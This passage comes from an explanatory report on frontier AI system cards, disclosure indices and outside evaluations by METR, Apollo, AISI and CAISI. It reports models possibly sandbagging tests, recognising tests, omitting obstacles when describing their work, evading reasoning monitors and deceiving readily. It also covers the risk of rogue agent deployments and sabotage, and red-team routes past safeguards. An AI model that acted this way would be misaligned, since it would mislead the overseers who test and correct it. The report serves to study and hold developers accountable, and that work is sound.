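| Result | Slightly lower scores than before on the High tests, slightly higher on the Critical ones | About 61% on a virology exam, against 21.6% for experts | That the model did its best |
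| Safeguard | Refusals by the model, plus separate filters | The release versions refused every request in one hazardous task | That the safeguards hold against determined attackers |
| Decision | Release on 17 November | Outsiders advised OpenAI but did not decide | That the remaining risk is acceptable |

The High rating is well supported. A model that scores nearly three times as high as virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work could plausibly help a beginner, although an exam does not show that a beginner could follow the advice in a laboratory. The judgement that the model falls short of Critical is harder to make. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the OpenAI card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating for biology but was "not so confident" that it didn't.

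Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. A slight fall in scores might be due to chance, a real loss of ability or sandbagging. SecureBio's results were also mixed, with gains on some exams and losses on two others, which fits an ordinary update. But if the model also held back on SecureBio's tests, SecureBio would have trouble detecting it.

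Ordinary researchers could not repeat this part of the check because the variants without safeguards were never public. Anyone who bought access after the launch would mostly measure how often the product refused requests.

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools they can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI separately tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated corporate network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the model completed all 12 tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. This supports the Critical rating, which was already the highest possible. A company has more reason to understate a danger than to exaggerate it, so readers most need outside confirmation of low ratings, such as OpenAI's finding that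 GPT-6.2 Sol, unlike Astra, falls below High for AI self-improvement.

### The late and missing cards of 2025

In 2025, three leading companies released important models without a card. Google was the first, making Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that a week later Google had still not published any documentation.

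Google also explained to the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. If the promise is read that way, a company can postpone a card by labelling a release experimental. In a later edition of the card, Google noted that it had changed the March model's label from "Preview" to "Experimental".

The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the model, and critics called it sparse. Google later published a much longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google denied the accusation.

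OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said there would be no separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. This rule is reasonable if weaker models carry less risk, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier. A month later, it published a web page of safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

The longest gap between a launch and its model card was at xAI, Elon Musk's company. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish the results at launch. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI by name, which is unusual between competitors.

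Criticism may have hastened all three disclosures, although Google had already promised to publish its own. Customers had been using each model for weeks before the company published. None of these episodes shows that a company changed its model or safeguards because of the criticism.

### Release practice in 2026

OpenAI now documents much smaller releases than GPT-4.1. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it launched the model. In October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two existing models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The GPT-6.2 card also came out on launch day.

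Google's documents also grew. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it gives more information than earlier cards did. The complaints of 2025 and a California law may both have contributed to these changes. Since January 2026, the law has required frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

Publishing a system card on launch day leaves less time to find mistakes. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had run with the wrong settings. The original scores had been public for 19 days. The correction appears in a dated change log, so readers can at least see that the scores changed.

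Models are harder for outsiders to follow while they stay inside a company. Employees may use a model to write code or do research for weeks or months before the public hears of it, because a card normally appears only on release. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on internal use, but it is no longer than a page (page 7). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a general account of how the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour when staff use it.

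OpenAI's internal rules can be demanding. Once GPT-6.2 Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework called for tighter isolation, encryption of saved copies and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment test, and staff had to wait before they could use it as a coding agent. The public learned about this because OpenAI later released Astra. In the November card, OpenAI called Astra its first externally released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

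### Releases that changed

The clearest delay on record is Astra's. OpenAI first judged that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then paused Astra about a month before the launch because the model had triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. It began a staged launch two days later. A limited set of organisations got access first, and only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cybersecurity functions, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

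The written threshold came before the finding, and a pause and a restricted launch followed. This sequence is good evidence that OpenAI's risk assessment affected the release. The card contributed less directly, since the pause came before OpenAI published it, and the company might have run the same assessment without publishing anything. OpenAI also set the threshold itself and decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

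A smaller change to GPT-6.2 Astra is better dated, and an outside tester, SecureBio, observed it. SecureBio got access on 26 October and tested a variant with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. In one task, SecureBio asked for help getting dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models had refused every such request, but this variant refused 2.1% of them.

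SecureBio reported this on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated versions, and with the filters off, the new variant refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

The versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the repair added a second safeguard behind one that already worked. Suppose attackers made 10,000 such requests and the filters missed 1%, or 100. If the models behaved as they did in the test, the first variant would have helped with about 98 of those and the updated one with none. The real gain is probably smaller, because a jailbreak that gets past the filters may also work on the model.

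This comes close to a dated record of an outside finding changing a product, but OpenAI's earlier launch plan is missing. The first variant was early, and OpenAI's staff might have noticed the weakness themselves in the remaining 18 days. SecureBio's account did not come out until 2 December, so readers could not compare it with the card on launch day.

In the same card, OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and that it had made another late fix, adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz noted that this only partly solved the problem.

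When OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) publicly records this decision, but the government's request came out of a private briefing.

In one case, the published text may have changed a product. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less helpful to people building rival frontier models. A reader on the forum Hacker News quoted a passage from the *System Card* in which Anthropic explained that, unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, this one "will not be visible to the user", so a customer could have received worse answers without knowing why.

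Two days later, Anthropic revised the card. The change log in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 refers to an "initial version" of the safeguard. In a fuller version of the log, Anthropic explained that the safeguard now hands such requests to one of its Opus models and is the same kind of safeguard as the others. The timing suggests that the reaction to the card mattered, although Anthropic may already have been reconsidering the safeguard. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the hidden safeguard if Anthropic had left it out of the card.

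### Candour and control

Companies do publish unflattering results in their system cards. In the November card, OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. Journalists use these admissions. The Next Web reported in the headline of *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted Astra was better at hiding.

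This improves on the Hugging Face cards, most of which had no section on limitations. It also gives OpenAI's staff a reason to settle awkward questions before launch, because someone has to write down an answer. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the weakness in monitoring, and Mowshowitz saw no sign of a plan to correct it.

The developer also chooses the tests. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so unchanged alignment scores can be less reassuring than they look. OpenAI described both GPT-6.2 models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz read the same scores, which fit either interpretation, as a sign that the company was losing ground, since tests tend to become more misleading as models improve.

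Wording matters too, especially for ratings such as "low" that have no fixed scale. The developer also decides when to publish the card, so in the autumn of 2026 readers received a long technical document on the same day as the product it described.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after three and a half years, during which he worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought the problem was cultural and that adding a rule would not solve it.

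Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the central argument of an essay by David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI. Robinson argued that OpenAI works by "trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He held that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, and gave a breach of Hugging Face's systems as an example. He repeated his criticism of OpenAI's culture in a National Public Radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

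Robinson is one former employee, and the complaint is about haste and culture, not false reports. Still, few people were better placed to see whether preparing a card slowed a launch. The best evidence on OpenAI's side is the pause before Astra's release, two months earlier, which shows that the company would hold back a model that crossed its highest cybersecurity threshold. But Robinson's objection also applies to the many launches that cross no such threshold, where a team can complete every test and publish every result before anyone has had time to act on them.

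## Scoring developers on what they disclose, 2023 to 2026

System cards are long, and companies arrange them differently, so few readers can tell which developer discloses the most. Since 2023, several outside groups have compared developers' documents and given each company a score. They hope that a company will publish more, and perhaps take more care, if the public can see that it ranks below its rivals.

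### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers can build many products on. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored ten companies that make such models. Their first paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), says the aim was to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release these models.

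For each company, the researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about one leading model. Each yes earns one point. In the original list, 32 questions covered what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the work of people who label data. Another 33 covered the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 35 covered how people get and use it.

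Developers earn points only for disclosure. A company that publishes what it pays its data labellers gets the point on wages even if the pay is very low, and one that pays well but doesn't publish the figure doesn't get it.

Two researchers score every answer separately and settle any differences by discussion. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 answers. Each company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them or supply more information. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to about 19 answers each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

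The researchers have changed their method twice:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers, from public sources | The companies, in reports written for the index | Seven companies for themselves; the researchers for the other six |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
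| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |

In 2025, the researchers also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that sent no report. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed on an average of eight. The 2023 search, done only by people, probably missed some disclosures too, which would have made that year's scores too low.

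### Company scores over three editions

The table lists every company in the 2025 edition. A dagger marks the six whose reports the researchers prepared that year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46† |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
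| DeepSeek | – | – | 32† |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26† |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18† |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14† |
| xAI | – | – | 14† |
| Average of the six companies in all three editions | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the index does not yet cover the longer system cards of 2026.

### Why the average fell by 17 points

The average score in an index can fall even if no company discloses less. Suppose three companies score 70, 60 and 50, for an average of 60. The next year, the first company drops out of the index but keeps publishing as much as before. The other two disclose more and gain five points each, and the researchers add two companies that have always published little and score 20 each. The average falls to (65 + 55 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 40.

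Harder questions can have the same effect. If the researchers replace ten questions that every company passed with ten that none can pass, every score falls by ten points.

Much of the fall in 2025 came from changes in which developers the index covered. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, and the four that joined averaged 21.5. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2.

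Some of those six points come from a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company writing its own report can include facts that no outsider could find. For the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. Some individual scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29. Five of the seven scored lower than in 2024.

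The new questions could still explain some of those losses, so Wan and colleagues looked for companies that had given a fuller answer on the same subject a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had said how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, and it published no technical report.

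These reductions are real, but they concern newer models, and the companies did not withdraw what they had said about the old ones. Several large developers did become more secretive, but the industry as a whole changed much less than the drop in the average from 58 to 41 suggests. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own announcement, mentions the new criteria and the new companies, but a reader who saw only its title and the two averages would get the wrong impression.

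The rise from 37 to 58 the year before needs similar care, because in 2024 companies could also earn points for facts they had never published before. But the questions were the same, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average.

### What companies published while researchers scored them

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* provides the most direct evidence that a ranking can change what companies disclose. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) counted every answer containing information that had not been public when the scoring began. The 14 developers supplied 233 such answers, an average of 16.6 each. Without them, the average score would have been about 44 instead of 58.

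Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs released the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Companies gave the new information during the scoring, in answer to the researchers' questions, so the scoring probably caused most of these disclosures.

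Other answers required very little of the companies. Data labour was the most common subject of new answers, partly because several companies earned points by stating that they hired no outside labellers. The only new fact OpenAI disclosed was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was not accurate enough.

The effect also seems to depend on companies continuing to take part. Developers ranked in 2023 scored only about one point more in 2024 than those new to the index, which suggests that they had not formed lasting habits of disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but in 2025 it gave no figures for its next model and referred instead to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes.

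The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the researchers fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the third edition. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

Customers may give companies a stronger reason to take part than the ranking does. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a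 high one.

### Grades from experts and scores from language models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge companies' safety practices as well as their openness. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered.

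Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in six areas, each grading the areas they knew. The 37 indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute averages the grades within each area and then across the six. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

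Expert judgement can pick up things that a list of yes-or-no questions would miss, but outsiders can't easily check it. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are also strange tests of openness. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, even though a company could openly disagree with that call.

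*AI Transparency Atlas*, which also surveyed Hugging Face cards, instead automates the scoring. Its software, built at the College of Wooster and New York University, searches for public documentation on a model. Three language models then rate each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

The three projects disagree sharply about xAI:

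| | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 | AI Transparency Atlas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Disclosure on 100 questions | Safety practices, using 37 indicators | Completeness of public documentation |
| Who scores it | University researchers | Seven outside experts | Three language models |
| Weights | Equal | Each expert's choice | Fixed, with 45% for severe risks and safety tests |
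| xAI's result | 14 out of 100, joint last | F, seventh of nine | About 80%, among the highest |

Part of the gap may reflect a real improvement. The Transparency Index scored Grok 3, and xAI has since published model cards for later models, including Grok 4.1, whose documentation the Atlas reviewed. But the Atlas gives little weight to the training details that xAI keeps secret, and language models may score a well-organised document more generously. The Transparency Index found that its own AI agent sometimes returned material that looked relevant but wasn't.

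### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. Wang and colleagues later looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They found the least evidence on protecting weights, where 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024. Those companies may still have kept their promise, since a company can guard its weights well without describing how.

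In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute this better result to new disclosures that some companies made for the index. The two studies cover different sets of companies, so their figures can't show how much disclosure rose. Neither study checked whether any company had improved its security.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies also pledged to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies it graded had published one by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute grades companies whether or not they signed the pledge, so this is not quite a compliance rate.

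An important commitment in the frameworks also became weaker. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. A yes-or-no question about whether a company publishes its risk thresholds would miss this change, because the company earns the point whatever it promises to do when a model reaches them.

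### Writing for the index

A company that wants a better score can tailor its answers to the questions. In 2025, the Transparency Index sent companies a sample answer for each question, and almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, followed the sample's format. This makes IBM's report easy to compare with others, and the facts in it are still useful. But openness was easier for IBM than for a frontier developer, which has more secrets to protect in its larger models. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about that computing power.

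Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies can game the index, for example by putting forward their most transparent model instead of their most important one. They also admit to scoring generously. The 2025 edition has stricter criteria. A company could once earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stricter questions are harder to game, but each revision makes it harder to compare scores across years.

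### What equal weights hide

Each question is worth one point, so subjects with more questions count for more. The 2025 index has 20 questions on training data and nine on computing power, but only five on a model's risks and five on what the developer did to the model to reduce them. A developer would get 29 points for disclosing everything about data and computing power, compared with ten for disclosing everything about risks and how it reduced them.

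The Atlas would rank the same two developers in the opposite order. It gives 20% of the total to data, hardware, software and energy, and 49% to severe risks, safety tests and remedies. The right weights depend on what the reader needs to know. A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on pirated books needs information on data, while an official worried about biological weapons needs information on safety tests.

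The Transparency Index publishes each company's report and its scores by subject, so readers can apply their own weights. This works well for a researcher or a large customer, but it does less for somebody who sees only the ranking, which is supposed to put pressure on companies.

### Whether higher scores go with safer conduct

The Transparency Index argues for disclosure because it gives customers, journalists and lawmakers information they can act on. It doesn't claim that an open company is a responsible one. Bommasani and colleagues write that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or a government puts pressure on them.

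None of these scoring projects tested whether a higher score leads a company to behave more safely. The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison because it grades information sharing separately from current harms, an area that covers benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three best grades in both areas. The pattern is weaker among the lower-graded companies. Z.ai and Alibaba shared less than Meta, but each got a C- for current harms while Meta got a D-.

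Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the leading three also have large safety teams and budgets, which could explain both sets of grades. The institute says it is hard to tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. A company could therefore raise some of its grades by describing safeguards it already has.

The closest evidence that a ranking can influence companies comes from an older index, which in 2018 rated 26 large technology and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Lauren Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies, 14 civil society groups and others, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. But the index rated written policies, so a company could improve its score by rewriting a policy without treating its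 users any better.

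## Outside evaluators at the frontier laboratories, 2023 to 2026

An index can score only what a company publishes, but a few outside organisations see more because developers let them test unreleased models or read confidential documents. Most of this work falls short of a full third-party audit, since the developer invites the evaluators, helps set the scope and usually checks the report before publication. Still, dated records exist for several engagements, showing what the outsiders advised and what the developer did next.

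### From GPT-4 to standing agreements

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team from the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves to other computers and acquire money without human help. The team found them ineffective at this. It could not retrain the model and did not see the version that OpenAI released. The team later became METR, which now also reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe.

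Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people to reach a goal. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of the model because it deceived so readily. Anthropic said it had largely corrected the problem before the launch. Developers keep training a model after early tests, so Anthropic might have fixed it without Apollo's advice.

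The British government set up what is now AISI in late 2023, and the United States soon created a similar institute. In 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 it made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). It has since been renamed again, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its agreements with companies are still voluntary.

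### How an engagement works

An outside evaluation starts with a contract, which normally includes a nondisclosure agreement that determines what the evaluator can publish. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, describes the negotiations for a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR agreed to write a private report for each company and one public report on all four.

The developer then provides access. For METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies shared internal models and confidential information. The models were the companies' most capable internal ones, and the information covered how staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). This let METR study agents that customers had never seen. It concluded that some could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running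 without human knowledge or permission.

Outside evaluators have between a few weeks and a few months for a review. METR's first review for Anthropic took 69 days, from the arrival of a draft on 20 August 2025 to publication on 28 October. Its second, which METR (2026) published on 12 March, took 29 days.

Some evaluators run their own tests, while others examine the developer's evidence. The tests can be narrow. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated an upper limit on what the model could do, but did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse. METR also left out most of the risk that a model might sabotage the laboratory it works in, because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

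An outsider's test results can mislead if the developer has left out relevant information. METR therefore asks developers to complete an assurance checklist by confirming or denying a set of assumptions. One is that METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance the company has seen. Another is that nobody has trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

Finally, the developer reads the evaluator's draft. It can correct mistakes and remove secrets, and it may also be able to veto publication, as Anthropic could in METR's second review for the company. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future.

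### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or tampering with the training data of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's argument, but did not build an independent case.

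METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and samples from earlier alignment tests. It was also allowed to ask Apollo about its tests of the early version of Opus 4. Anthropic completed the assurance checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR was able to interview only one person before publication. That person's account did not differ substantially from the checklist.

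METR's questions uncovered one mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without losing them, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the issue in another model's system card.

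Anthropic thus learned something about its own training because of an outsider's question. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind, and Anthropic suggested steps toward this for future models. METR called the steps promising, but Anthropic had not yet taken them.

Most of the other changes were to the text of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR agreed that the risk was low, although it thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal hidden misbehaviour.

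The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic its assessment on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms it dropped after the revision.

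METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. All eight concerned the report's reasoning or information, so Anthropic could resolve them by explaining itself better, without changing the model or its safeguards. METR still thought the evidence for the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities was weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Five had initially said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

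METR recommended stricter capability tests and more monitoring of coding work inside Anthropic. Monitoring then covered about 10% of that work. The recommendations remained in the second version of the review, and addressing them would have taken more work than rewriting an argument.

Neither review could have influenced the original release, because customers were already using the models. METR counted the weeks that Opus 4.6 had been public without a major incident as evidence of its safety. Without that evidence, METR would have been less confident, so the same review before launch might have been less favourable.

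OpenAI extended its internal monitoring of AI agents around the time of METR's October 2026 review of that monitoring.

### Advice before OpenAI released gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could download and retrain the model, and the company could not take the release back. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then measured how dangerous it had become. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports the results.

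METR and other outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method (METR, 2025). They read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, and met the researchers. METR could recommend only better tests or better ways to bring out the model's abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask for advice on whether to release the model.

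METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own tally comes to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI told METR why it had not adopted the other recommendations. Its changes included correcting a biology test that had overestimated performance and rerunning it on every model. It also added training material that more closely resembled the test, which made its simulation of an attacker more demanding.

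The most important recommendation that OpenAI did not fully accept was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic. When METR raised the point again, the company said it had set its biology and chemistry thresholds before testing, but it did not reveal them, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied its own standard. OpenAI also asked METR to delete a comparison between the draft and published papers, because it considers drafts confidential. METR deleted the comparison without changing its conclusions.

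OpenAI concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and released the weights. The review clearly changed the tests, since the method published after the advice differs from the earlier draft. It is impossible to tell whether the review changed the release, because nobody published results from the tests as OpenAI first planned them.

### Rival companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70%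 of the questions.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. A competitor has the skill to find such faults and a commercial reason to publicise them, but it may soften its criticism if it knows its rival is about to report on its models.

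There is little sign that these results changed either company's products. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing priorities, and it pointed to improvements in GPT-5. But it had launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the two reports came out, and it did not attribute any particular improvement to Anthropic's tests. The exercise may have been more useful for the testers, who could see how their methods worked on unfamiliar models.

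### Faults that government testers found

The clearest examples of fixes after outside testing came from security tests by the British and American governments. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two faults that could have let a skilled attacker take over that computer and pose as the customer on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

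AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May to August 2025, its staff looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and met with the company about once a week. They had access to unreleased safeguards, models with certain restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor users. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its rules or to retrain its filters. OpenAI did not publish how many reports led to no change.

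The repeated tests give some evidence that the repairs worked. Late in the testing, AISI needed more sophisticated methods to defeat the full set of safeguards, and its attempts set off many warnings. In ordinary use, those warnings would probably have led OpenAI to ban the account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process. Government testers found ways past the filters that protect Claude from misuse, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, and after one discovery it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

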